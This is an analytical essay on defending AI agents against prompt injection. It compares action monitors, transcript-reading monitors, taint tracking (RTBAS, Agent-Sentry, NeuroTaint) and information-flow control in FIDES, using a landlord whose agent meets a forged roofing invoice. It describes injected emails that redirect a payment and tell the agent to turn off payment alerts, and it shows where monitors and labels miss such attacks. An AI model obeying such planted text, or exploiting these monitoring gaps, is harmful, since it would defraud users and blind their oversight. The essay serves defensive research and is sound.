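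If the monitor doesn't see tool results, it never sees the email that took over the agent, so the email can't manipulate the monitor too. Some of the attacker's text may still reach the monitor inside the arguments of a call, such as the reference line of a payment. The drawback is that a call doesn't show where its values came from. Anthropic's engineers give the example of an agent that acts on a job whose number the user never mentioned. The monitor can't tell whether the agent found the number in query results or made it up. The engineers accept this drawback to protect against injection.

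### "Pay the invoice in my inbox"

Suppose the landlord types "Pay the invoice in my inbox". Her request doesn't name a payee or an amount, so the agent has to take both from an email. In one run, the email is a real bill from Norvell Roofing for repairing her roof. In another, the bill is fraudulent and Norvell has never worked on the house. The request and the agent's call are the same in both runs.

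This time the requests are identical too, so a monitor that reads the request and the call will flag genuine and forged invoices at the same rate, and will do no better than an action-only monitor.

The monitor's design only determines which mistake it makes. Task Shield would give the payment a high score in both runs, because the landlord asked for an invoice to be paid. Auto mode's instructions are stricter, and have the monitor treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. When a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, Anthropic's engineers wanted the monitor to block the deletion. A monitor that treated the invoice this way would block both the fraud and the roofer's genuine bill.

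In the example of 10,000 monthly payments, suppose that 12 of the 20 injected payments follow requests unrelated to paying anyone. A good request check catches those 12 with few false alarms, far better than an action-only monitor can do. Suppose the other 8 follow requests like the landlord's, along with 2,000 honest payments. If the monitor lets all of these through, it misses 8 attacks. If it flags them all, one flag in 251 is for an injected payment.

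Asking the user to confirm adds evidence that is in neither the request nor the call, because the landlord knows whether anyone has repaired her roof. This works only if she reads the question. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Its paid testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. People may take more care over a payment than over a line of code, and their answers do seem to depend on the kind of question, since Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. A landlord who confirms three invoices a month will probably look at each one, but an accounts clerk who confirms 300 may not.

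Developers could also supply the missing evidence by giving the monitor one relevant fact without the rest of the tool output. Anthropic did this after the Apollo tests, where the monitor could not read the output of a command that revealed whether a repository was public. Auto mode now checks whether the destination of an upload is public, private or trusted before the action runs. For invoices, the equivalent would be a list of suppliers and their account numbers that the agent cannot edit. Somebody would have to maintain the list, and it would not include suppliers who are new to the landlord.

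### Reading the whole transcript

The alternative is to show the monitor the whole transcript, including the emails the agent read. Suppose the inbox holds Norvell's genuine bill, with an account ending in 7731, and a later message from an unfamiliar address claiming that Norvell has changed banks and giving an account ending in 0958. The agent pays the second account. A monitor that sees only the request and the call can tell only that the agent paid an invoice, as the user asked. A monitor with the transcript can see that the account number came from the second message and that the sender's address differs from the one on the bill, and it can stop the payment.

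The whole transcript does not always show whether an action is harmful. If the only relevant email is a well-made forgery, it looks like an ordinary bill to the monitor, and whether the landlord owes the money depends on facts outside the run. A longer input can also make real monitors perform worse. It cannot lower the total variation bound, but real monitors may fall well short of that limit.

A monitor that sees the whole transcript still has to infer where the agent got each value. A transcript normally marks which text came from the user and which from a tool, but not which text the agent took a particular value from. If the same account number appears in a bill, a reminder and a forwarded message, the monitor has to guess which of them the agent followed. If the amount is the sum of three bills, it appears in none of them, and the monitor has to work out that the agent added them. The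 agent may also have written that the user confirmed the account, and the monitor must check that claim against the user's messages.

Language models often fail to make such comparisons unless told which ones to make. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) gave nine models records in which an assistant stated a customer's personal details, some of which had leaked from another customer. In the easiest version, the leaked value was the wrong kind of information, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address. The records contained enough evidence for a 20-line program to identify every case, but the models averaged 60.9 percent, where guessing would score 50. When Xu told the models to check whether the value was the right kind for its field, their average rose from 58.9 to 83.8 percent.

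The transcript also exposes the monitor to the text that misled the agent. If the email gives a false reason for the payment, as the fake library page did, that reason may mislead the monitor too. A developer can use a different model as the monitor, or warn it about injected text, but the attacker's text could still mislead it because it is also a language model.

Showing a monitor the whole transcript can make it worse at telling harmful behavior from harmless behavior if the transcript is long. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of an agent that reads a user's email, works out what the user owes friends and pays them. The transcripts came in pairs, one harmful and one harmless, that differed only in the violation. The researchers lengthened them with irrelevant searches and had monitors rate each one for suspicion from 1 to 5. Monitors became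 suspicious of the harmless transcripts too. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the gap between the average scores for harmful and harmless transcripts shrank to almost nothing beyond 50,000 tokens (the words and word fragments in which models process text).

One of the violations resembles the landlord's case. The user asks the agent to pay the logistics lead, a file gives that person's name as Jake, and the agent pays Olivia. Only a monitor that reads the file's contents can catch this, yet the monitor was poor at telling such pairs apart even in short transcripts. This may be partly because it was instructed to treat actions without explicit authorisation as not suspicious.

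Yang and colleagues did better by dividing the work. One model read the whole transcript and wrote a neutral list of relevant facts, and a second model judged only that list. For most kinds of violation, the gap at the greatest length rose above 1.5 points, although the weakest of the seven models they tested gained little on the harder kinds. However, they wrote a separate extraction prompt for each kind of violation, so the first model was told in advance what to look for, as Xu's models were when they got their hint. The first model also reads every email, including any that an attacker wrote.

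Evaluations of monitors against uncooperative agents likewise find that more context does not reliably make a monitor better.

Showing a monitor more text does not always help it tell correct actions from errors. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, asked six models to approve or reject batches of one to eight planned actions, such as changes to a shop's orders. Each batch came in a correct version and a version whose last action contained an error, such as exchanging an item for one the customer hadn't asked for. The agent had not yet carried out the actions, so the monitor could not see their results. With batches of two retail actions, Meta's Llama 3.3 caught 79.5 percent of the errors and rejected 19.4 percent of the correct batches. With batches of eight, it caught 97 percent and rejected 93.5 percent. All six models were best at telling correct batches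 from faulty ones when the batches had only one or two actions.

The larger batches contained less text overall in this experiment, so length cannot explain the decline. The missing results explain much of it. When Han and colleagues restored them, the difference between Llama's detection rate and its false-alarm rate rose from 0.035 to 0.490 for batches of eight actions, compared with 0.602 for batches of two.

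Anthropic's engineers found that adding tool results made their monitor worse, while Han and colleagues found that removing them made theirs worse. The engineers added the agent's own messages at the same time, so their test doesn't isolate the effect of the results. The two monitors also judged different things. Anthropic's test set was about whether a user agreed to a deletion, which depends mainly on what she wrote, but a monitor checking whether an order number belongs to the right customer needs what the database returned. An invoice that the landlord asked her agent to find is more like the order number, because the monitor needs the email to check the account, and an attacker may have written that email.

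## Can labels on data be followed through a language model?

A monitor that reads a transcript has to guess where the agent got an account number. The software around the agent could instead record the source by labeling an email when it arrives and passing the label on to everything the agent derives from it. Programmers call this taint tracking and have long used it to detect attacks on ordinary software. It works there because a program's code determines which values go into which results. A language model has no comparable code to inspect, so a tracker has to overestimate, guess or test what each output depends on.

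### Taint tracking in an ordinary program

A source is a place where untrusted data enters a program, such as a mailbox. A sink is an operation that can do harm with that data, such as a payment. A taint policy, as Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, define it, settles which inputs get a label, which results inherit it, and what happens when a labelled value reaches a sink. Under the usual rule, a result inherits the label if any of its inputs has one. If t₁ and t₂ are true or false according to whether two values have the label, then the label on their sum or product is

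t = t₁ ∨ t₂

where ∨ means "or". Constants that the programmer wrote into the code have no label.

This program pays a bill:

```
1  mail := read_email()
2  account := account_number_in(mail)
3  if "final notice" in mail then amount := 4200 else amount := 0
4  send_payment(account, amount)
```

Line 1 is the source and line 4 is the sink. Line 2 copies the account number out of the email, which is an explicit flow, so `account` gets the label. On line 3, the email determines the amount, but the program copies nothing from the email. This is an implicit flow. Both 4200 and 0 are constants, so the usual rule leaves `amount` without a label. Whoever wrote the email still controls how much money leaves the account, even if the email contains no figure.

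A tracker can catch this flow by labelling everything the program assigns inside a branch whose condition is labelled, but this misses some implicit flows. Suppose `amount` starts at 0 and line 3 raises it to 4,200 only if the email contains the words "final notice". If the email lacks those words, line 3 assigns nothing, so the tracker adds no label, even though the amount is still 0 because of what the email contained. To catch this kind of flow, the tracker has to analyse the code as well as monitor the program as it runs.

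Schwartz and colleagues distinguish two errors. Overtainting is labeling a value that did not come from a source, which usually leads to a false alarm. Undertainting is missing a flow from a source to a sink, and therefore an attack. They add that deciding when to introduce a label is often easier than deciding when to remove one.

### One email, four tool calls

Now suppose a language model replaces lines 2 and 3. It reads the email and writes the call, with no assignments or branches that a tracker could follow. It can reword the email so thoroughly that none of the original phrases remain, or choose a tool because of the email without using any of the email's words.

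The cautious rule gives each output the labels of everything the model read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced the FIDES system, uses this rule in its basic form and concedes that it may be too conservative. The alternative labels an argument only if it contains text that also appears in a labelled source.

Suppose the landlord asks her agent to read the morning's mail, tell her brother about anything that concerns the house, and remind her tenant that the boiler service is on Thursday. A forged email from Norvell Roofing reports a leak around the chimney, demands a payment of 4,200 euros to the account ending in 0958, and asks any assistant reading it to make sure bank notifications don't disturb the owner. The agent obeys, and makes four tool calls after reading the email.

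| Call | What it owes to the email | Label everything | Match strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message to brother: "Rain is getting in by the chimney" | The content, reworded | Labelled | Missed |
| Message to tenant: "Boiler service on Thursday" | Nothing | Labelled wrongly | Not labelled |
| Payment of 4,200 euros to ...0958 | The amount and account, copied | Labelled | Labelled |
| Turn off payment alerts (no arguments) | The decision to act | Labelled | Missed |

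The cautious rule catches all three calls that depended on the email, but it also labels the message to the tenant. It would label every later call in the session too, including a payment that the landlord orders herself an hour later. String matching raises no false alarms here but misses two of the three calls.

Even a correct label doesn't show that a call is an attack. The landlord, for example, wanted her brother to hear about the leak. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between what influenced an action and what justifies it. For instance, a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it.

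Label creep is the spread of labels until they cover almost everything. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated it in teams of agents that share tasks of up to 20 tool calls. Their labels mark sensitive data rather than untrusted data, but spread the same way. Each simulated agent keeps any label it picks up, and no agent can remove one. The researchers measured the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

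This share was lower when more of the agents could communicate directly, because a message that passes through an intermediate agent leaves its label there. Its correlation with the density of connections was −0.96. Dividing the work among more agents also helped, but in densely connected teams the number of connections to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. Labels still spread when every agent had exactly the direct connections that the task required, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that agent systems need a safe way to remove labels as well as a good layout.

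### Estimating what an output depends on

Most of what an agent reads has little effect on its next action, so a tracker could try to identify the parts that matter and pass on only their labels. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review, describes this as trading soundness for usefulness, since misjudging which parts matter could leave a dangerous output without a label. But a system can avoid much of that risk by generating the output again from only the selected parts, because the new output cannot copy text or follow instructions from an email that was left out of the model's input.

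*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that hides parts of an agent's history before the agent acts. The system divides the history into regions and gives each one a label for how far to trust it and another for how private it is. Before each action, a screener estimates which regions the action needs. The system combines those regions' labels into one that is at least as restrictive as each of them, and hides every region whose label is more restrictive than the combined one. The agent then chooses its tool call using what remains. If the policy for that tool does not permit the combined label, the system asks the user to confirm. The result of the call inherits the combined label, along with any label of its own.

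In the landlord's example, a good screener would find that the reminder to the tenant needs only the landlord's request, so RTBAS would hide the email and send the reminder without asking her. If the screener wrongly judged that the reminder needed the email, RTBAS would ask her an unnecessary question. The agent would have to decide on a payment without seeing the email if the screener wrongly judged that the payment didn't need it.

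For this reason, Zhong and colleagues argue that screener mistakes can make the agent less useful but cannot compromise security. The argument is persuasive for instructions hidden in the email, since a model that hasn't read them can't follow them, but less so when missing information causes harm. Suppose the landlord says "Pay the roofer unless he has written to cancel", and the screener hides the roofer's cancellation. The agent then wrongly pays him, and the call appears to depend only on trusted text.

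Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. The first prompts a language model to identify which regions matter. The second uses attention scores from a small open model to estimate how strongly each part of the input affected the output. A neural network trained on 40 AgentDojo cases then turns these scores into a verdict for each region. On a separate set of 37 tasks involving private data, the first screener found exactly the right categories of private data for 70 percent of tool calls, and the second did so for 57 percent.

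On AgentDojo's attacks, with GPT-4o as the agent, RTBAS prevented every attack that violated its policy. In one further case, RTBAS did not track an injection because the researchers had labelled the text containing it as the user's own. Under attack, the agent completed nearly as many tasks as it did without a defence. With no attack, its completion rate fell by 10 percent with the language-model screener and 7.4 percent with the attention screener. The researchers skipped any call that would have needed confirmation, so the agent would have completed more tasks with a user answering the requests. On banking tasks, the language-model screener roughly doubled both the price and the running time.

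AgentDojo's Slack tasks often require the agent to read a website and act on it. The agent completed only 22 percent of these tasks with the language-model screener and 33 percent with the attention screener. Better screening wouldn't solve this, because the actions really do depend on untrusted text. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to find a recipe for lamingtons and buy any special ingredients. The shopping list has to come from the website, so RTBAS should ask the user to confirm the purchase. It should also ask the landlord who says "Pay the invoice in my inbox" to confirm the payment, regardless of whether the invoice is genuine or forged.

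### Matching known values and known patterns

String matching works better when the defender knows in advance which values matter. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, which stops agents from disclosing protected data, searches every argument of a proposed call for exact copies of protected values. It also recognises the outputs of calculations that the developer has registered beforehand. For example, a developer can register the rule that an income of $175,000 puts a customer in the "premium" tier. If policy allows using income for financing but not for marketing, the monitor blocks a marketing call that contains "premium", even though the income itself does not appear.

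In a replay of recorded calls, the monitor blocked all 21 prohibited calls and allowed all three authorised ones. This confirms that the code works as designed, but the calls contained the kinds of copying it was built to recognise. The monitor would be little help against the forged bill, because nobody can register in advance every way an email might affect a payment.

An experiment in the same paper illustrates how hard it is to detect data's influence on an output when the data isn't copied into it. The researchers gave two models customer profiles that differed only in income, and told the models not to use it. Calls made with different incomes differed in 58 of 60 pairs, but calls made with the same income differed in all 120 pairs, mostly in wording. The product tier, the one field that income would be expected to affect, was the same in every call. A tracker that treated any change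 in the output as evidence of influence would therefore have raised false alarms.

*AGENT-SENTRY* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) uses string matching on records of earlier legitimate runs and attacks to learn how an agent normally behaves. For each action that changes something, it records which tools the agent had used to retrieve information and whether each argument came from the user's request or from a tool's output. It traces arguments through exact and approximate matches, with special rules for items such as bank account numbers and email addresses. It sorts the resulting patterns into three graphs, one for patterns that occurred only in legitimate runs, one for those that occurred only in attacks, and one for those that occurred in both.

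When the agent proposes an action, Agent-Sentry allows it if its pattern appears only in the legitimate graph and blocks it if the pattern appears only in the attack graph. If the pattern appears in both graphs or neither, a language model judges whether the action serves the user's request. Like Anthropic's monitor, this model receives the request and the agent's tool calls but not the content the tools retrieved.

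Sequeira and colleagues tested Agent-Sentry on the same 6,733 records it had learned from, which extend AgentDojo. It allowed 94.6 percent of legitimate runs and 9.5 percent of attacks. The judge alone allowed 91 percent of legitimate runs and 19 percent of attacks, so adding the graphs halved the number of successful attacks. When Agent-Sentry learned from only half of the records and the researchers again tested it on all of them, it allowed 79.6 percent of legitimate runs. If it still allowed 94.6 percent of legitimate runs in the half it had learned from, it allowed only about 65 percent of those in the other half.

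The graphs were least decisive where the landlord would need them most. After Agent-Sentry had learned from every record, 62 percent of the banking records and 70 percent of the Slack records still had patterns found in both legitimate runs and attacks, compared with 27 percent of the travel records. Showing Agent-Sentry more legitimate behaviour let slightly more attacks through, because some patterns it had blocked as attacks also appeared in legitimate runs. It then had to pass those cases to the judge, which was sometimes wrong.

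"Pay the invoice in my inbox" is such a case, because the honest and fraudulent runs have the same pattern and the judge can't read the email.

### NeuroTaint

NeuroTaint, presented by Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) in *Ghost in the Agent*, is the most complete attempt to follow labels through a language model. It audits runs after they have finished, so it can explain an attack but does not stop one. A developer lists which tools are sources and which are sinks. NeuroTaint then builds a provenance graph in which each node is a tool call and the edges record how labelled content moved between calls. The graph also covers memory that the agent saves for later sessions. For every call to a sink, NeuroTaint uses the graph to find the sources that could have reached it, then tests each of them.

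The first tests look for explicit flow, starting with the cheapest:

1. While the agent is running, NeuroTaint adds a unique random code, called a canary, to the text that a source returns. If the code turns up in a sink's arguments, the agent must have copied it.
2. It compares the source with each argument and measures the longest sequence of text that occurs in the same order in both, allowing gaps. It reports a flow if this is at least 15 percent of the length of the shorter text.
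3. It converts both texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measures how similar they are. For most content, a score of 0.60 or more counts as a flow. This is how it can link "Forward all emails" to a reworded instruction.
4. It splits a long source into short passages and compares each with the argument, because one malicious paragraph has little effect on the embedding of a whole web page.

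If none of these tests finds anything, NeuroTaint looks for implicit flow. It replaces the suspect source in the record of the run with a neutral result, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the call. The model is only predicting what the agent would have done, and its stated confidence is not a measured probability. A live defence could instead run the agent again and observe what it does.

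Cai and colleagues also built a benchmark, TaintBench, with 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, content from a source is supposed to reach or influence a sink. In the other half, a source and a sink may both appear but have no such connection. NeuroTaint flagged 187 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms. Its precision, the share of flags that were right, was 0.921, and its recall, the share of real flows that it found, was 0.935. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R:

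F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

NeuroTaint scored 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a baseline that Cai and colleagues based on FIDES. NeuroTaint found all 60 flows that left a canary or matching text, 75 of the 85 that mainly required comparing meaning, and 37 of the 40 implicit flows.

The gap between the two systems is partly due to a weak baseline. A detector that flagged all 400 scenarios would have had a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.667, well above the baseline's. The baseline raised no flags in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. That looks more like a failure to connect it to those frameworks than a weakness of cautious labelling, which should flag too much rather than too little. On InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two benchmarks by other researchers that test for unsafe actions, the two systems scored almost the same.

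TaintBench also suits NeuroTaint's design. Its categories of real flow correspond closely to NeuroTaint's tests, with one category each for canaries, matching strings, meaning, passages and implicit influence. Cai and colleagues fixed the scenarios and their labels before comparing the two systems, so they could not have adjusted them to fit the results. They also report using a stricter similarity threshold, 0.95, for what they call "safe-control policies". If that threshold applied to the scenarios without a real flow, it made NeuroTaint less likely to produce false positives, and its reported precision is too high.

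Cai and colleagues' example of an implicit flow is easier to detect than it looks. A poisoned search result tells the agent to submit its findings to a certain web address before doing anything else, and the agent complies. The agent's call contains the attacker's address, copied exactly from the search result, so string matching could have found it, even though they describe such attacks as leaving no trace of the data at the sink. An instruction to turn off payment alerts would be a harder test, because that call takes no arguments.

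The false alarms point to a more serious limit. NeuroTaint flagged all 14 scenarios in which a source and a sink shared a topic but nothing flowed between them. If 100 of the 200 harmless scenarios had been of this kind and it had flagged them all, its precision would have been about 0.65. Such overlap is common in ordinary work, where an agent may read an email about a roof and then write to someone else about the same roof. Comparing meaning can also miss real flows. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) argues that similarity between embeddings is a poor guide when an output is short or is structured differently from its source.

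NeuroTaint's results also depend on which model runs the agent. Cai and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini for the main test. When they ran the agent on Claude Opus 4.6 instead, recall fell to 0.547. They think recall fell because the stronger model often refused to act on planted text, so some of the flows TaintBench expects never happened.

A flag from NeuroTaint means only that outside content reached a sink, so Cai and colleagues had a second model judge which flagged actions were unsafe. Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed all 16 false alarms and only 8 of the 187 real flows. GPT-4.1 mini also dismissed the false alarms, along with 61 real flows. Cai and colleagues told the second model to treat the source as untrusted or sensitive, so it did not have to work out whether the user had wanted the content used.

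NeuroTaint would probably fail on one version of the landlord's matched pair. In the honest run, she types Norvell's account number herself, and the agent also opens a genuine bill that contains it. In the fraudulent run, the number comes only from the email. The number in the payment matches a labelled source in both runs, so NeuroTaint would flag both. Its counterfactual test could tell them apart, because in the honest run the landlord's order would still lead to the payment if the bill were removed. But NeuroTaint uses that test only when it finds no matching text.

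## What does information-flow control guarantee, and what does it cost?

Labels record where data came from, but they don't stop anything by themselves. Information-flow control adds rules about which labelled data may reach or affect which actions. Ordinary software enforces these rules before each action, so persuasive wording in an email can't get around them. The rules also block some work that the user wants done. Researchers at Microsoft measured both effects with FIDES, a system that applies ideas from 1970s computer security to language models.

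### An order on labels

Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) generalized these rules. Every file, variable and user has a label, and a relation between labels determines where information may flow. In current notation, A ⊑ B means that information labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. If A ⊑ B and B ⊑ C, then A ⊑ C must also hold. Otherwise, a program could move information from A to C through B even though the rules forbid moving it there directly.

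When a program combines data labelled A with data labelled B, the result gets their join, written A ⊔ B. The join is the least restrictive label to which both may flow:

A ⊑ A ⊔ B and B ⊑ A ⊔ B

if A ⊑ C and B ⊑ C, then A ⊔ B ⊑ C

Denning shows why a rule that let a sum go where one of its inputs may not would fail. If a program may store a + b in a file but may not store a there, it can set b to 0 and store the sum, which is then a. A finite set of labels is a lattice if it has an order that defines which flows are allowed, a join for every pair of labels, and a lowest label.

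The simplest lattice for confidentiality has two labels, with public ⊑ secret. A finer one labels each document with the set of people who may read it, and the join is then the intersection of the sets. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article from June 2026, has the example of an agent that answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Marco, who has no right to see them yet, has also written. A reply that the agent writes after reading both messages has the label

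{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own. Nobody has attacked the agent here, and the rule simply prevents a blunder.

Denning was concerned with leaks, but in 1977 Kenneth Biba reversed the rule to protect data from corruption. Under his strict integrity rule, a program may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself and change only data no more trustworthy than itself. In the notation above, trusted ⊑ untrusted, so trusted data may go anywhere, but untrusted data may go only where nobody relies on it. A looser version, the low-water mark, lets a program read anything but lowers its level to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. Reading one untrustworthy file can therefore leave a program unable to change the data its job requires until it restarts.

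An agent's context, meaning all the text its model has read so far, needs a label for each purpose. Suppose the landlord's request contains details that only she may read, and the agent then opens a public web page about the price of roof repairs:

(trusted, {landlord}) ⊔ (untrusted, everyone) = (untrusted, {landlord})

The context is now untrusted, like the page, and private, like the request. If the rules require a trusted context for payments, the agent is no longer allowed to pay anyone. It is also not allowed to post what it writes on a public forum. FIDES labels a user's messages as public by default, which would make the combined context untrusted and public.

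### How FIDES works

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes a planner called FIDES. A planner is the part of an agent that sends the conversation to a language model and handles the tool calls the model generates. FIDES begins by labelling the user's message and every tool result. Labels can apply to single fields. For example, an email's sender address may be trusted even if the body is not, because a mail server can authenticate the address. The model's output gets the join of the labels on all its input.

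Each proposed tool call has one label for the decision to make it and another for each argument. Before FIDES executes a consequential call, it checks these labels against a policy for that tool. The basic integrity policy requires the decision and all the arguments to be trusted. The basic confidentiality policy applies to tools that send data out, and requires every recipient to have permission to read what the agent sends. For some tools, a call needs to satisfy only one of these policies. The landlord can then tell her agent to give the roofer her tenant's phone number, which he would otherwise have no right to see, but a stranger's email cannot make the agent disclose it.

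With labels and checks alone, the agent would have the same defect as the low-water mark, because after reading one email it could no longer do anything important. To avoid this, when a field in a tool result has a more restrictive label than the context, FIDES stores the field in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can use the name as an argument in another call, and FIDES fills in the contents when it runs the call. The context stays trusted because the model never reads the hidden text.

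Some tasks, such as summarising, require a model to read the text. FIDES passes the variable to a quarantined model, a separate language model without tools, and stores the answer in a new variable with the labels of everything used to produce it. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this division of labour in 2023. The planner can require an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. FIDES can enforce the format by allowing the quarantined model to generate only words that fit it.

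The label includes the answer's format, because a short answer has little room for an attacker's instructions. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among eight items carries at most three. A policy may therefore let the planner act after reading a yes or no from an untrusted email. The planner can also read a variable's full contents, but the planner's context then takes on the variable's label.

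### The landlord's payments

When the landlord tells her agent to pay Norvell Roofing, the planner has read only her message, so the decision and the arguments are trusted and FIDES makes the payment.

When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, FIDES hides the body of every email from the planner. The planner has the quarantined model write a summary and displays it. The forged bill's instruction to pay reaches only the quarantined model, which can't make payments, though the instruction may still distort the summary. If the planner opens the forged bill itself, it may follow the instruction and propose the payment, but its context is now untrusted, so the policy check blocks the call. The check would allow an identical call from a trusted context.

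Hiding data also lets some legitimate payments go through. Suppose the landlord orders the payment herself, but the agent has to look up the invoice number in her mail. A planner that has labels but can't hide data would read the email and no longer be allowed to pay. FIDES can pass the invoice number along without the planner reading it, as long as the policy allows an untrusted reference on a payment.

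The request "Pay the invoice in my inbox" is harder to handle. The landlord decided to pay, so that decision is trusted, but the amount and the account number come from an email. The basic integrity policy therefore blocks the payment whether the invoice is genuine or forged. In their tests, the Microsoft researchers used a looser policy for sending money, which checks only the label on the decision, not those on the arguments. That policy would allow payment of either a genuine or a forged invoice, although a developer can write stricter conditions for particular arguments, such as the account number.

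An attacker who controls only one bit of what the planner reads can still make the user lose money. Suppose the landlord says "Pay Norvell the 4,200 euros once he writes that the roof is finished". The planner needs only a yes or no from her mail. Someone who forges an email from Norvell can change the answer to yes, and she pays for an unfinished roof. The forger can't choose where the money goes, because the account number came from the landlord.

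### What the guarantee covers

If the policy requires a trusted decision for a call, the integrity guarantee is that the planner chose the call with no text labelled untrusted in its input, except for short answers that the policy allows. This holds whatever the attacker writes, because the check doesn't depend on the wording.

For confidentiality, FIDES aims at a property called explicit secrecy. Take one particular sequence of steps by the agent, and let g be its effect on all the data that the tools can read and write. Write d₁ =_L d₂ if two starting states of that data agree on everything public. Explicit secrecy requires that

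if d₁ =_L d₂, then g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

Explicit secrecy requires that the same steps leave the same public data behind, whatever the secrets were. Suppose the landlord's bank balance is secret and her agent can post on a public notice board. A tool that copies the balance onto the board violates the condition, since different balances produce different notices. If the agent instead posts "Roof repair postponed" only when the balance is low, the condition holds because the wording doesn't depend on the balance. A neighbour who knows the agent's habits can still infer that she is short of money. Noninterference, a stronger property, would rule out this leak through the choice of action, but it would also forbid nearly all public actions after the agent had read a secret. Leaks through timing or the size of network packets are also outside the model.

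The formal definition treats the arguments of each call as constants, so it would not count a violation if the agent read the balance in one step and typed it into a notice in the next. In FIDES, labels follow the balance through the conversation, so a confidentiality policy can still block the notice.

Software can also enforce safety policies, which are rules it can check against the sequence of actions as the run proceeds, such as a limit of three payments per run. The paper describes enforcing them as an easy extension of the planning loop, but its experiments did not include this extension.

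All of this assumes that the labels and policies are right and that the user, the tools and the planner's model are not hostile. One banking test shows how much depends on the labels. The user asked the agent to change her password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the untrusted transaction descriptions from the planner but showed it the amounts and dates, which were labelled trusted. The planner judged one large payment suspicious and changed the password, and no policy blocked this. Whoever sends the user money chooses the amount, so in a real bank a stranger might be able to trigger the change.

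FIDES also treats replies to the user as harmless, so it is not designed to stop an AgentDojo attack that makes the assistant recommend a certain place to visit. For the same reason, it would not block the phishing message that researchers planted in Bunq's banking assistant. Because the text keeps its untrusted label, the application could warn the user or refuse to display it.

### The AgentDojo results

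AgentDojo, which many researchers use to compare defences, simulates four workplaces: an office suite, a travel agency, a bank and the chat service Slack. It has 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, which are goals an attacker wants the agent to achieve. To test security, the Microsoft researchers paired each user task with every injection task from the same workplace and planted the attacker's instructions in data the agent would read. Programs checked whether the agent had achieved the user's goal and whether it had achieved the attacker's.

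The attack named the tools the agent needed for the attacker's goal. With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against a basic planner without policy checks. Against FIDES without policy checks, 21 succeeded, because the planner sometimes opened a hidden variable and followed the instructions inside. With the checks on, no injection succeeded. AgentDojo's programs had counted three successes, but the researchers inspected them and found that none was real. The programs sometimes counted an attack as successful when the agent had called a tool but the policy had blocked the call.

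No injections succeeded against the basic planner either once it had labels and policy checks, so the checks, rather than the hiding, explain the result. AgentDojo doesn't come with labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. In effect, they knew where every attack would come from. The experiment shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't measure how often a company would get the labels right.

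Hiding helps the planner complete more tasks. Under the same policies, FIDES completed on average 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o, and 16 points more with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The table gives the results for o1 without attacks, in percent.

| Workplace | Share of tasks that are data-dependent | Basic planner, no checks | Basic planner, checks | FIDES, checks |
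|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 5.0 | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 10.0 | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 43.8 | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 42.9 | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |

Among its main findings, the paper reports that FIDES completed only 6.3 percentage points fewer tasks than a basic planner. That result is for o1 with data hiding on and policy checks off. With GPT-4o, the same comparison gives a drop of 23.7 points, because GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model when it should have. The guarantee requires the policy checks to be on. With checks on and the four workplaces weighted equally, FIDES with o1 completed about 61 percent of tasks, compared with about 84 percent for the unprotected planner, a drop of about 23 points.

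### Which tasks suffer

A task is data-independent if one fixed sequence of actions solves it whatever the data contains. "Send my last three emails to Bob on Slack" is data-independent because the agent can fetch the emails and forward them without reading them. "Summarise my last three emails and send the summary to Bob" is also data-independent, although the agent needs the quarantined model to write the summary.

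A task is data-dependent if the right actions depend on what the agent finds. "Do today's tasks on my to-do list" is an extreme case, since the list could contain almost any task. If the list is untrusted and the planner opens it, FIDES blocks every consequential action that follows. Some data-dependent tasks require the planner to see less untrusted data. To decide whether to create a calendar event, the planner may need only a yes or no about whether an email asks for a meeting, and the quarantined model can then extract the details without showing them to the planner. The version of FIDES in the AgentDojo tests didn't enforce restricted formats such as yes or no, because the researchers judged that most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need them. The results therefore don't show how safe or useful it is to let the planner see a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted data.

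The losses were greatest in banking and Slack, where more than two-fifths of the tasks are data-dependent. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also what an injection is meant to make it do. With o1, FIDES completed 56.2 percent of the banking tasks, equal to the share that are data-independent. On Slack, its completion rate was within 3 percentage points of the data-independent share there. A better model would probably not complete many more of these tasks under the same policies.

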